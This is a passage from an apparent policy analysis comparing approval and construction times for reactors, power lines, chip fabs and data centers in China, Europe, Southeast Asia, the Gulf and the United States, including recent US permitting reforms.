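| Reactors approved | 6 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 8 |

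*Can China break the ‘cost curse’ of nuclear power?* by Liu, He and colleagues (2025) puts the usual construction time for a Chinese reactor at five to six years, roughly half the French or American figure. Zhangzhou 2, the only Chinese reactor to join the grid in 2025, took 62 months, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026). Construction time is normally counted from the first pouring of concrete for the reactor building, so it excludes earlier approvals.

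Those approvals are harder to time. The State Council approved a fifth reactor at Haiyang, on the Shandong coast, on April 27, 2025. Construction began on October 31, 2026, according to Global Times' *Phase III of Haiyang Nuclear Power Complex starts construction*. During those 18 months the project also needed a construction permit from the nuclear safety regulator. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission took 16 to 24 months on each of its three latest construction permits. A Chinese company has usually spent years preparing the site and getting it into the national plan before the State Council decides. Formal approval of a reactor may therefore not be much quicker in China than in the United States.

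Approvals have also run ahead of construction. Global Times reports that 56 reactors are either under construction or approved and waiting to start. In May the US Energy Information Administration had counted 36 under construction, in EIA's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled since 2016* (2026). That suggests roughly 20 are waiting, or about two years' work at the nine construction starts that the World Nuclear Association and IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) both report for 2025. (The EIA counts six.)

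Even so, China missed its nuclear targets of 58 gigawatts by 2020 and 70 by 2025. It fell short because the government froze approvals after the 2011 Fukushima accident and suppliers struggled after the pandemic, according to *Китай одобри разширяване на ядрените си мощности за 25 млрд. долара*, a Bloomberg story on Investor.bg. The target for 2030 is 110 gigawatts. By the EIA's count, the reactors operating or under construction in May add up to about 98, so at current building speeds China may miss that target too.

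### Other power plants, power lines and fabs

China added 543 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today's *China added record wind and solar power in 2025* (2026). That is more than four times the data center capacity that Rystad Energy expects the United States to add from 2027 to 2030. Solar made up 315 gigawatts, wind 119, and coal and gas about 93. The total overstates the gain in electricity, because a gigawatt of solar panels produces perhaps a sixth as much over a year as a gigawatt of nuclear.

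Solar construction has since slowed sharply. China added about 124 gigawatts in the first ten months of 2026, according to pv magazine's *Chinese PV Industry Brief* (2026). The likely cause is not permitting but the end of guaranteed prices for new solar and wind projects in June 2025, which developers had rushed to beat. China's total generating capacity still grew 10.9 percent in the year to October, to 4,160 gigawatts, according to Xinhua's *截至10月底全国累计发电装机容量达41.6亿千瓦* (2026).

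China moves power from the interior to the coast on ultra-high-voltage lines, which can carry it more than 1,000 kilometers with small losses. The country opened four in 2025 and now has 46, according to S&P Global. (Sxcoal, citing a later count from the state-owned utility State Grid, gives 43 projects.) State Grid plans 15 more by 2030, which would raise transmission capacity between provinces by 35 percent, according to Enerdata's *China plans 15 new ultra‑high voltage transmission lines by 2030* (2026).

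One of the newest lines runs 1,055 kilometers from Shaanxi through Henan to Anhui. State Grid connected the Anhui section in November 2025, nearly three months early, according to Power Line's *SGCC commissions Anhui section of ±800 kV UHVDC line ahead of schedule* (2025). Construction began in early 2024 and took about two years. SunZia is somewhat shorter and took nearly three years to build. Faster construction therefore accounts for only about a year of the difference in total time between the two projects.

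The best figures for fabs are older. VerWey (2021) found in *No Permits, No Fabs* that Chinese fabs took a little under two years on average from the start of construction to production. That measure also excludes approval time.

### How a project gets approved

In China, some projects need government approval, while others only have to be registered. The State Council approves nuclear reactors. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the central planning agency, approves the biggest power lines. It recently approved another line from Shaanxi to Henan, according to Global Transmission. Provincial or local governments decide on coal plants and wind farms. Solar farms and data centers generally need only registration, though a large data center must also pass a review of its energy use.

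How readily China approves projects can depend heavily on which level of government decides. In late 2014 Beijing handed approval of coal plants to the provinces, which gained the jobs and investment while the whole country bore the risk of building too many. *Why Has China Overinvested in Coal Power?* (Ren, Branstetter et al., 2019) estimated that approval rates were about three times as high when the provinces decided.

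Developers can get land more easily in China than in the United States. The state owns all urban land, and village collectives own most rural land. A local government can expropriate rural land for purposes the law counts as public, including energy projects and planned urban development. It pays compensation and can then lease the land to a company. The same government often plans the industrial park and recruits the company, so developers seldom face anything like a contested rezoning. Many parks also have flood, earthquake and similar studies done for the whole site in advance, so companies can start building soon after they get the land.

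State-owned companies then build most of the large energy projects, usually with loans from state banks. Liu and colleagues say low-interest finance and stable electricity prices helped the nuclear companies. A lender that expects the government to keep its word can also release money earlier, so a pending permit is less likely to hold up equipment orders.

Local officials have a career reason to hurry. Their superiors in the Communist Party decide their promotions and have long counted growth and investment in their favor, though researchers disagree about how much these matter. National leaders also use approvals to support the economy. China approved the 11 reactors in August 2024, the month after party leaders called for meeting the year's growth goals, the South China Morning Post reported. Global Times' *China approves 4 new nuclear power projects* (2026) calls nuclear projects "an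 important driver for expanding effective investment".

China requires environmental assessment before construction, and developers of projects with major effects must publish a report and take comments. But the officials who judge the report answer to governments that often want the project. Since 2016, developers have been able to seek environmental approval at the same time as other approvals rather than before them. Residents can sue, but courts work under Communist Party leadership and rarely halt a project that senior officials support. Developers run little risk of a lawsuit like the one over Utah's Uinta Basin railway.

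China is adding staff for nuclear safety reviews. The environment ministry, which oversees nuclear safety, recently set up separate departments for construction and operation, according to Global Times' *China’s environment authority adds nuclear power safety divisions amid industry expansion*. The number of licensed reactors should rise from 65 to nearly 100 by 2030. Without more inspectors, the regulator could limit how fast China builds reactors, as its American counterpart might in the US.

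### The plan to move data centers west

Most of China's internet users and technology companies are in the east, while the best sites for wind and solar farms are in the west and north. In early 2022 the central government launched "Eastern Data, Western Compute", a plan to steer new data centers toward eight hubs. Four of them are in Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou, where land and power are cheaper and the climate is cool in many areas.

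Officials steer developers partly by making it harder to build elsewhere. Beijing has barred new data centers from its central districts since 2018. National rules from 2024 limit a new large data center's total electricity use to 25 percent more than its computing equipment uses, or 20 percent more in the hubs. These limits are easier to meet in a cool climate.

Energy has since become a larger part of the plan. A central policy from June 2025 coordinates data centers with energy projects, according to the South China Morning Post's *China hopes to power AI boom with green energy*. Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds that the five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 goes further by treating computing as demand that can absorb surplus wind and solar power in the west. The five-year plan also introduces "green direct connection", which links a data center to a clean power source.

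Blackridge Research, which sells data on construction projects, puts Chinese data center capacity at about 40 gigawatts in 2026, up from 32 at the end of 2025 (*Top 5 Data Center Projects in China 2026*, 2026). The figures don't separate the time developers spend getting approval from the time they spend building.

Many of the earlier data centers have sat idle. Local officials, encouraged by their superiors, fast-tracked construction, and companies announced more than 500 projects. At least 150 were complete by the end of 2024, but as much as 80 percent of the new capacity was unused, according to *MIT Technology Review* reporting cited by TechRadar. A Reuters story reposted by Low (2025) similarly reports that 20 to 30 percent of capacity was in use and more than 100 projects had been canceled. In July 2025 central planners were assessing the whole sector, and the government was working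 on a state-run cloud service to sell the surplus, according to Malay Mail (2025).

Distance is part of the problem because data takes time to travel, so a site far from its users suits model training better than services that must respond immediately. The Strategist's *Abundant electricity isn’t enough* also blames competition between local governments, which led them to build speculatively and leave the centers poorly connected to each other. Irene and Nick argue in *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, published in the newsletter ChinaTalk, that Beijing is now backtracking on the move west.

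A more hopeful view, published in Sixth Tone, is that owners can refit the idle centers and start-ups in poorer regions can use them cheaply, much as later internet companies used the fiber-optic cable left over from the dot-com boom. The utilization figures are also more than a year old, and demand for AI computing has grown quickly since. But a center with outdated chips in the wrong place adds little to China's AI capacity, even if a local government approved it quickly.

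### When China stops a project

The central government can stop a whole class of projects as easily as it can speed one up. It suspended all reactor approvals after Fukushima, and in 2012 resumed them only for the coast. Companies had already prepared sites in the inland provinces of Hunan, Hubei and Jiangxi. Officials in a county across the Yangtze from the Jiangxi site had petitioned against it, partly over safety. More than a decade later, every Chinese reactor operating or under construction was still in one of eight coastal provinces, according to Yicai's *China Approves 10 New Nuclear Reactors Worth Over USD27 Billion*. The western computing hubs therefore have to rely on wind, solar, coal or hydropower, or on power from elsewhere.

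No American moratorium on data centers has covered as much territory for as long. The coastal program has also been less steady than the table above suggests, because the State Council approved no new commercial reactors from 2016 to 2018.

Residents have stopped individual projects too, usually through protests rather than hearings or courts. In 2007 people in the coastal city of Xiamen marched against a plant that would make paraxylene, a chemical used in polyester. The government moved the plant down the coast to Zhangzhou, where it later had two explosions. Ningbo dropped plans for a paraxylene plant after protests in 2012.

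Nuclear fuel plants have met the same resistance. In July 2013 hundreds of people marched in Jiangmen, in Guangdong province, against a uranium-processing plant worth about $6 billion. The city canceled it the next day. In 2016 Lianyungang, north of Shanghai, suspended preparations for a plant to reprocess used nuclear fuel after several days of protest.

American opponents usually need far longer than a day to defeat a project. Chinese local officials who want promotion have to avoid unrest as well as deliver growth, so a large protest can change their minds quickly. But these cases are all at least ten years old, and the authorities have since tightened their control over protests and social media. People may also fear a chemical or uranium plant more than a data center.

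### Does the political system explain the speed?

How fast China builds, and why, affects forecasts that authoritarian states would lead an industrial explosion, a hypothesized feedback loop in which AI-run factories and robots build more of themselves at a rising rate. Other countries could copy China's speed if it comes from practice at building, but not easily if it comes from central control.

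Power lines are the best evidence that central control helps China build quickly. Wang (2025), in an energy digest from the Beijing Institute of Technology, contrasts China's "whole-of-nation" system with decade-long approvals across American states, but also credits standardized, Chinese-made equipment. Equipment can't explain much of the difference between SunZia and the Shaanxi–Anhui line, because most of SunZia's delay came before construction began. The middle of the Chinese line runs through Henan, which, unlike an American state in that position, can't veto a line the NDRC has approved. Provinces do bargain over prices and volumes before approval, however, and those that would receive the power sometimes prefer their own plants. Some of China's approval lag is therefore hidden in the planning stage.

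For reactors, a fairer test is to compare different designs within China, and the same designs inside and outside it.

| Reactor | Design | Country | Months from first concrete to grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanmen 1 | AP1000 | China | about 110 |
| Vogtle 3 | AP1000 | United States | about 120 |
| Zhangzhou 2 | Hualong One | China | 62 |
| Karachi 2 | Hualong One | Pakistan | about 67 |

Sanmen 1 was the world's first AP1000, an American design, and its builders faced late design changes and faulty coolant pumps. Despite having every political advantage described above, they finished only about ten months faster than the Americans at Vogtle. Chinese companies have since developed their own version of the design. Two units at a new site, Bailong, are planned to take 56 months each, according to World Nuclear News, or about half as long as Sanmen 1. If the builders come close to that, the political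 system can't be the reason for the improvement, since it was in place both times.

The Hualong One is a Chinese design based on reactors that Chinese companies had already built many times. A Chinese company built one in Pakistan, Karachi 2, almost as quickly as Zhangzhou 2 in China, and the EIA reports that Chinese firms generally take five to seven years to build a reactor at home or abroad. This suggests that much of the speed comes from the builders and their suppliers. But Pakistan's government wanted the reactor and China lent most of the money, so Karachi 2 doesn't show that the same company could build as quickly in a country with determined opponents.

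Several practices help Chinese companies build reactors quickly. The EIA describes a standard approach to design, licensing and construction, with reactors built in batches of 6 to 10. Global Times' *Intelligent manufacturing reshapes nuclear power construction* describes a factory that cuts and welds reactor pipes before they reach the site. Repeated orders also let companies keep trained crews together, while the builders at Vogtle had to train a workforce for a kind of project the United States had not started in decades.

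Lower costs are less convincing as a separate explanation for China's speed. A new Chinese reactor costs about $3 billion, according to *China Approves Eight New Nuclear Reactors Worth USD24 Billion* (Lin, 2026), while the two at Vogtle cost more than $30 billion together. Lower prices make it affordable to order ten reactors a year, but they don't shorten the construction of each one. Some of the saving also comes from building quickly, because the developer pays less interest and fewer months of wages. Liu and colleagues attribute the low costs mainly to domestic suppliers, whose pumps, tubes and cranes can cost half as much as imported ones.

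Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* argues that China builds reactors quickly because the state directs the work. This is at least partly right, because suppliers invest in factories and companies keep their crews when they expect the government to approve more reactors every year. Liu and colleagues also think central control of the nuclear industry helps keep rules stable and designs standard.

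A country can place steady reactor orders without an authoritarian government. Like China, South Korea built up its own suppliers and brought costs down, and it kept building reactors after becoming a democracy in the late 1980s. In France, costs rose when the country moved away from a proven American design. American suppliers had little reason to expand, because companies never finished most of the large reactors licensed in the 2010s.

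Quick approval helps least with equipment that China can't yet make. Export controls deny its chipmakers the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon. A local government can provide land for a fab and approve it quickly, but the fab can't make the most advanced chips efficiently until Chinese companies learn to build those machines.

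## How do approvals differ between countries, and do projects move to the fast ones?

When a government stops approving data centers, developers usually look for the nearest place with spare power, and that place often tightens its own rules within a few years. Choosing a site for its looser rules or faster approvals is called regulatory arbitrage. It explains less about where chip fabs are built, because they tend to follow subsidies and customers.

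### Ireland's limits on grid connections

Ireland restricted new data centers without ever formally banning them. In November 2021 its energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, told grid operators to offer a data center a connection only if that suited the needs of the electricity system. The regulator said a moratorium would be inappropriate, but its criteria were so strict that they amounted to one, according to William Fry's *CRU publishes long awaited final policy on data centre connections*. The research firm DC Byte counted only one larger project completed while the criteria applied, according to Computertrends' *Irsko se po čtyřleté pauze znovu otevírá pro výstavbu datových center*.

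Ireland's data centers still used more electricity, largely because companies could keep filling sites that already had connection agreements. Their consumption rose 10 percent in 2025 and reached 23 percent of all metered electricity, according to official statistics in Business News This Week's *Ireland Data Centre Expansion*. A halt to new connections can therefore take years to affect how much computing a country runs.

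The regulator replaced the criteria on December 12, 2025, four years after imposing them. Mondaq's *Back Online* sets out the terms for sites requesting 10 megavolt-amperes (roughly 10 megawatts) or more, a group that includes almost every commercial data center in the country. The developer must provide new generators or batteries, on site or nearby, that can cover the site's entire demand, and can't draw more from the grid until they are running. Within six years of the site's opening, new Irish renewable projects must also supply 80 percent of its yearly use.

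A data center developer in Ireland therefore has to develop a power plant too, with its own planning permission and grid connection. Much of the approval delay may move from the data center to the plant. According to Computertrends, new hyperscale sites, the very large ones that cloud companies use, are realistic only after 2027.

Some developers have bypassed the grid. In March 2026 Pure Data Centres launched a 110-megawatt power system in Dublin that runs independently of it, and its supplier said that companies were building five more in the city, according to The Irish Times' *What the world can learn from Ireland’s battle to power data centres* (2026). Others may have gone elsewhere. An industry lobbyist, who has an interest in making the case, said in October that connection delays still deter investors, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre policies risk decline in tech industry*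 (2026). The Irish government wants new sites to be built beside wind and solar farms in other regions because the Dublin grid has very little spare capacity, according to Mondaq's *Ireland's Policy Pivot On Data Centre Delivery*.

### Dutch limits on size

Amsterdam halted new data centers in 2019. The Dutch government followed in February 2022 with a nine-month national ban on hyperscale sites while it wrote permanent rules. The ban exempted a campus that Meta planned at Zeewolde, east of Amsterdam, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government halts hyperscale data centers pending new rules*. But the state refused to sell Meta some of the land it needed, and Meta dropped the plan.

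Since January 1, 2024, the Netherlands has barred data centers that exceed both 10 hectares and 70 megawatts, except in a few areas, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Challenges in the Dutch Data Center Market*. One Amsterdam data center has a 78-megawatt connection, but its three 85-meter towers occupy only 2.3 hectares, so the ban would not have stopped it even without its earlier permit, NL Times reports. Developers who can build upward can avoid a limit on land more easily than one on power.

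The Netherlands had three hyperscale data centers when Techzine's *Seven new hyperscale data centers to be built in the Netherlands* reported plans for seven more. At least two of the seven got their permits before the restrictions, so the planned construction doesn't show that the rules have failed. Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport, already has more than 30 data centers, and four of the seven are planned there.

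In the Netherlands, the province of Utrecht banned new data centers in 2021, and Leiden, Breda and Westland are working on similar measures.

### Did Johor grow because Singapore paused?

Singapore stopped approving new data centers from 2019 to 2022, after a decade of building had strained its land, water and power. It then resumed approvals in small batches. In 2023 it awarded about 80 megawatts to four operators, and in 2024 it promised at least 300 more. Because Singapore still limited how much capacity it approved, companies that wanted hundreds of megawatts had to build elsewhere.

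Many developers chose Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. AsiaOne's *Malaysia's resource anxiety tests Asia's fastest data centre build-out* (2026) calls Johor the "overwhelming" beneficiary of Singapore's pause on new data centres and puts its gain at US$35 billion. Sites planned or under construction would bring the state's capacity to 7,000 megawatts, eight times what it has now.

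Johor's location supports this account, since a data center there can serve users in Singapore with only about a millisecond of extra delay. But 7,000 megawatts is about five times Singapore's entire data center capacity, so most of those projects would not have fit in Singapore even without a pause.

Johor also had cheap land and quick approvals. Malaysia can approve a power supply in as little as 12 months, compared with three to five years in the major Asia-Pacific hubs, according to S&P Global Ratings in The Business Times' *Malaysia data centre boom enters ‘reset mode’ as resource, funding realities bite*. US export controls were a third cause. They have barred Chinese companies from importing the most advanced AI chips since 2022, but the companies could still rent the chips in other countries.

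ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, leases about 90 percent of the computing capacity in Johor, according to industry and government sources in The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*. That estimate may be high, because a source familiar with DayOne, a large Johor operator, told the newspaper that less than 40 percent of DayOne's bookings were for TikTok, which used the space for ordinary processors. Even so, Singapore's pause probably did more to start Johor's boom than to determine its size.

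### Johor becomes more selective

The Malaysian state of Johor set up a committee in April 2024 to check each project's water and power needs before it could apply for planning permission. In November 2025 the state stopped approving the two simplest classes of data center, because their cooling can use up to 50 million liters of water a day, according to The Business Times' *South-east Asia seeks data centre investments*. Residents of southern Johor held Malaysia's first protest against a data center in February 2026. That month the prime minister said the federal government had been turning away projects unrelated to AI for about two years.

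Johor still remained open to large AI campuses. An urban planner quoted in CNA's *Malaysia’s curb on non-AI data centres seen as ‘strategic throttle’* described the federal policy as a throttle "rather than a full brake." By July 2026 a federal task force had approved 27 data center projects, 16 of them in Johor, according to *27 Data Centre Projects Worth RM225.97 Billion Approved In Malaysia*. Water use looks modest so far. In The Straits Times' *Johor won’t sacrifice people’s well-being for data centre investments*, the state's chief minister said that the 19 operating data centers had been allotted about 1 percent of Johor's treated water.

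Electricity may be harder to find. Malaysia's 117 approved data centers could demand up to 23,500 megawatts, nearly 60 percent of the generating capacity planned for the peninsula in 2035. Actual demand will be much lower if companies keep reserving more than they need. In 2025 they used 850 of the 1,550 megawatts they had been promised. The government now penalizes operators that use less than 85 percent of the power they declare. In October it was holding 24 new applications until it had checked the supply, according to Malaysiakini's *24数据中心申请暂未拍板，政府将先确保电水充足* (2026).

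The US government has since added its own approval. From November 19, 2026, exporters need a US license to send advanced AI chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the user is a company headquartered in the United States, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Nvidia told the server makers Dell and Supermicro to stop shipping AI servers to Malaysian buyers, according to The Rakyat Post's *No Permit, No Chips* (2026). Operators had 90 days to get a license but no instructions on how to apply.

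An independent operator in Johor could now wait longer for that license than for any local approval. A banker in Kuala Lumpur told The Straits Times that his institution had paused new deals and expected the industry to wait three to six months for clarity. A former project manager said up to half of the future capacity that customers had signed for in Southeast Asia "may not happen". The Johor official responsible for investment expects some delays but few cancellations.

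Property analysts had already noticed more interest in Thailand as Malaysia grew stricter. A developer who moved there would still face the chip rule, because Thailand is on the same list as Malaysia.

### The Gulf campuses

In May 2025 the American and Emirati presidents attended the unveiling of a planned 5-gigawatt campus near Abu Dhabi. Work began on the first gigawatt, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). This phase, Stargate UAE, is a project of the Emirati company G42 with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. Its first 200 megawatts are due by the end of 2026.

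Within about a year of the announcement, workers had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and were installing equipment inside, according to an executive at the builder, Khazna, cited in *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026). If the first 200 megawatts open on time, they will have taken about 19 months. That is a normal construction time by Goldman Sachs's figures, so the developers saved time mainly by avoiding the wait before construction.

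The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) attributes the country's advantage to state-backed companies that plan power plants, transmission lines and much of the demand together. They still have a lot to build, because the full campus would use a quarter as much electricity as the whole country does now. A 1-gigawatt gas plant for data centers is under construction, and a solar and battery project that can supply another gigawatt around the clock is due in 2027.

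Chips for the campus needed American approval. In November 2025, six months after the campus was unveiled, the Commerce Department cleared the first large sale to G42 and a similar one to Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company. The new chip rule also covers the UAE, with an exception for preapproved organizations, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE in March 2026, and Iran's military later named Stargate as a target in a video. In response, the UAE was by September replanning the Stargate campus as a network of smaller, hardened sites, according to a Reuters report relayed in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026). Building and supplying them all will take longer, even though the government can approve them quickly, because every extra site needs its own grid connection,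 backup power and cooling.

### Chip fabs in three countries

TSMC has started fabs in Japan, the United States and Germany since 2021. These dates come from the company's announcements.

| Fab | Announced | Construction began | Production began | Months before construction | Months from construction to production |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumamoto, Japan | Nov 2021 | Apr 2022 | Dec 2024 | 5 | 32 |
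| Phoenix, first fab | May 2020 | Apr 2021 | late 2024 | 11 | about 43 |
| Dresden, Germany | Aug 2023 | Aug 2024 | planned for late 2027 | 12 | about 40 |

The Kumamoto and Dresden plants are the fairest pair to compare because both make older kinds of chips, while Phoenix makes much more advanced ones. Dresden took seven months longer than Kumamoto to reach construction. The approvals it needed included the European Commission's consent to a €5 billion German subsidy, which came on the day of the groundbreaking ceremony. The groundbreaking may have had to wait for that decision, or officials may have timed the announcement for the ceremony. Crews in Kumamoto also worked around the clock once construction began.

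Most of the delay at TSMC's Phoenix fab came after construction began. In 2023 the company moved the start of production from 2024 to 2025, citing a shortage of workers skilled enough to install its equipment, though production began in late 2024. In January 2025 its chief executive, C.C. Wei, partly blamed permits, saying that every step had needed one and that the fab had taken at least twice as long as it would have in Taiwan. He also said TSMC had paid $35 million for experts to help write 18,000 rules where local ones didn't cover a fab. Later fabs at the site shouldn't need all of that work again.

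Older data show a similar ranking of countries. VerWey's paper for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology covers 635 fabs built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 and measures the time from the start of construction to production.

| Region | Average days |
|---|---|
| Japan | 584 |
| South Korea | 620 |
| Taiwan | 654 |
| Europe and Middle East | 690 |
| China | 701 |
| Americas | 736 |
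| Southeast Asia | 781 |

The average construction time for American fabs rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, when Taiwan's was 642. The American average for the 2010s covers only 22 projects, so a few slow ones could have raised it considerably. VerWey attributes part of the gap to permitting, though his data exclude permits obtained before construction. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 finding by a presidential advisory council that those permits could take 12 to 18 months for larger American fabs.

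VerWey's averages are too low for a leading company's fab today. TSMC's Kumamoto fab, the fastest of its three, took about 970 days, far more than the Japanese average. Newer American projects have also had trouble before construction. Tom's Hardware's *CHIPS Act beneficiaries 'mired in NIMBY fights and two-year permits'* lists Micron's New York fabs, SK hynix's planned memory plant in Indiana and Amkor's planned chip-packaging plant in Peoria, Arizona. Neighbors objected to Amkor's plant, so in 2025 the city swapped the land for a larger site a few miles away, where the company broke ground that October.

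TSMC's choices are weak evidence that companies move projects to countries with faster approvals. If speed had decided where it built, the company would have kept building in Taiwan and Japan. It went to Arizona for American customers and a federal subsidy of up to $6.6 billion. The European chip companies Bosch, Infineon and NXP each took a 10 percent stake in its Dresden plant.

### What else decides where a project goes

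Quick approvals attract data centers because developers will pay a lot to save time. In Nieboer's estimate, a year's delay can cost nearly $1 million per megawatt even before construction, when delays cost less. A megawatt running all year uses 8,760 megawatt-hours, so paying one cent more per kilowatt-hour adds about $88,000 a year. Avoiding a year's delay could therefore be worth paying that extra cent for a decade.

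Tax can matter as much as approval speed. Suppose servers cost $30 million per megawatt and a state charges 6 percent sales tax. An exemption would save the developer $1.8 million per megawatt, and the saving would recur each time it replaced the servers. So a county that offers quick zoning in a state without the exemption may still lose the project.

Distance limits some projects much more than others. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a site 1,000 kilometers away adds roughly 10 milliseconds to a round trip. That delay hardly matters to someone waiting a second or more for a chatbot's answer, and even less for training a model. But cloud companies copy customers' data continuously between several sites in a region, and usually keep those sites within about 100 kilometers of each other. A company with a large cloud region in Dublin or Amsterdam can't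 easily put its next building in Norway, which may be why developers accept Ireland's terms.

Data laws have a similar effect, because some hospitals, banks and public agencies must keep certain records in their own country. Training is the easiest work to relocate, but it needs the most advanced chips, which are the ones export controls cover.

### When a refusal only moves a project

Whether a local refusal reduces the total number of campuses built depends on how many usable sites are left. Suppose developers want to build 100 campuses a year, and each needs a site where power will be available in time. The table shows how many they could build if local governments refused some of those sites.

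| Sites with power | 10% refused | 30% refused | 50% refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 100 | 100 | 75 |
| 110 | 99 | 77 | 55 |

With 150 sites, local governments could refuse almost a third of them without reducing the total number of campuses built. With 110, refusing 30 percent would reduce the total by 23. A moratorium that has little effect one year can therefore block many campuses a few years later, after developers have used up the sites near existing power lines. On-site gas turbines increase the number of usable sites if developers can get the turbines and permits for them.

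Moving also takes time. The campus in the earlier example needed 12 months for site approval and 48 for its grid connection. If the council refuses at month 12 and the developer has to join a new grid queue elsewhere, the campus opens at month 60, a year late. If the developer had applied at both places from the start, the campus would still have opened at month 48, which is a good reason to file duplicate applications.

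In the United States, refusals so far seem to have moved or delayed more capacity than they have eliminated. The developers Tract and Vantage both turned to other sites after withdrawing, and Rystad Energy expects even another year of pauses in Texas to reduce national capacity at the end of 2029 by only about 4 percent. Cases like Tract's and Vantage's may overstate how often projects move, because a project that reappears elsewhere is more likely to make news than one that a company quietly drops. A proper test would follow every refused project for several years to see whether its developer built the same capacity elsewhere.

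Refusals may not stay rare, because projects that one place rejects can provoke opposition in the next. Dutch restrictions spread from Amsterdam to provinces and then to the national government in about three years. In Arizona, Pima County paused new data centers after Tucson refused water to the Project Blue data center. The property consultancy JLL estimates that 57 percent of data center projects worldwide ran at least three months late in 2025, with residents' objections among the causes, according to AsiaOne.

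The effect of moving a project abroad depends on whether capacity is counted for the world or for one country. A campus that goes to Johor instead of Singapore adds about as much to the world's computing. So does an American campus that goes to Abu Dhabi, but its chips are then within range of Iranian missiles and under another government's law. The US government has also made such moves harder for foreign companies than for American ones by exempting users headquartered in the US from the license it now requires in Southeast Asia.

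## What have lawmakers done to shorten reviews?

On December 3, 2026, President Trump signed the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which CBS News' *Trump signs sweeping bipartisan permitting reform bill aimed at boosting energy projects* describes as the biggest overhaul of federal permitting in decades. The law sets deadlines for agencies, limits lawsuits and exempts more projects from NEPA review. It will probably do more for power lines, pipelines and projects on wetlands than for a typical data center on private land, because it leaves zoning to states and local governments.

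Lawmakers and agencies have tried five main ways to shorten approvals, each of which affects a different part of the wait.

| Method | Example | Wait it affects |
|---|---|---|
| Exempt a class of projects | 2024 law on subsidized fabs | The whole review, unless another law also requires one |
| Set deadlines | Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 | The agency's study and decision |
| Limit lawsuits | BAAJA | The legal risk after approval |
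| Let work start early | EPA's 2026 proposal on air permits | The idle time before construction |
| Name one lead agency | Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 | Repeated studies by different agencies |

### Exemptions for fabs and data centers

In October 2024 President Biden signed the Building Chips in America Act, which exempted many fabs subsidized under the CHIPS Act from NEPA. A subsidized fab was exempt if its construction began by the end of 2024, if it received only loans or loan guarantees, or if grants covered no more than 10 percent of its cost.

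The first condition helped companies that were already building, such as TSMC in Phoenix. The exemption probably sped up their subsidies more than the opening of their fabs. Micron would still have needed its review in New York.

In July 2025, Trump's Executive Order 14318 directed agencies to look for similar shortcuts for data centers. It covers AI data centers that need more than 100 megawatts of new power, along with the pipelines, power lines, turbines and other equipment that serve them. A project qualifies if its sponsor commits at least $500 million, if it adds more than 100 megawatts of demand, or if officials select it. An AI data center of that size costs well over $500 million, so the dollar threshold matters mainly for the supporting projects.

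The order asked agencies to find categorical exclusions for these projects and to presume that federal funding for less than half of a project's cost doesn't trigger NEPA. But a president can't amend NEPA by order, so a court could reject an exclusion that the law doesn't support. The order also does little for a private campus that needs no federal approval.

The White House withdrew the central NEPA regulations in February 2025. A federal appeals court had ruled that the Council on Environmental Quality had no authority to issue binding rules, as POWER's *Permitting the AI Boom* explains. Each agency now writes its own procedures, with a template from the council, and can drop steps that the statute doesn't require. This can shorten a review by one agency, but a developer that needs approval from several may have to learn several sets of rules.

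### Deadlines, fees and lead agencies

The Fiscal Responsibility Act of 2023 limited environmental assessments to one year and environmental impact statements (EISs) to two, and it made the agencies involved in a project choose one to lead the review and produce a single document, according to Mondaq's *Permitting Reform Hitches A Ride On Debt Ceiling Legislation* (2023). If the lead agency misses its deadline, the developer can ask a court to order it to finish within 90 days. Having a lead agency saves time when several agencies would otherwise study the project one after another, but not when only one agency is involved.

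In 2025 Congress let developers pay for faster reviews. A developer that pays 125 percent of a review's expected cost is supposed to get an assessment in 180 days or an EIS in one year, according to POWER. Suppose a 500-megawatt campus needs an EIS that would cost $10 million to prepare. The developer would pay $12.5 million. Finishing a year sooner could be worth almost $500 million, by Nieboer's estimate of what delay costs before construction.

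At those prices, almost any developer of a large data center that needed a federal review would pay. But if the same specialists handle all the reviews, those for developers who haven't paid will take longer. The fast track would let an agency finish more reviews only if the agency also hired more staff.

### Starting work before the air permit

In May 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed to let companies do more construction on gas plants, data centers and factories before they receive an air permit. They could clear and excavate land, bring utilities to the site, and install wiring, piping and cement pads, according to Inside Climate News' *Trump’s EPA Seeks Looser Construction Rules for Gas Plants, Data Centers*. They would still need the permit before installing the equipment that pollutes.

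Suppose a gas plant needs 12 months for its permit and 24 months for construction, including 8 months of work that the proposal would allow before the permit is issued. The developer would finish the plant in month 28 instead of month 36. A developer whose turbines won't arrive for four years would save no time.

Lawyers for environmental groups object that officials will find it harder to refuse a permit after a company has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the site. Keri Powell of the Southern Environmental Law Center told Inside Climate News that a gas plant could be nearly complete by then. The Micron case gives this objection some support, since the defendants have already argued in court that the project is too far along to turn back.

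The EPA's proposal concerns major sources of pollution. Virginia's environmental agency issued guidance in January on smaller ones, including the backup generators at most data centers. The guidance lets developers start constructing the buildings that house the computers, but not the foundations for the generators.

### How the 2026 act passed

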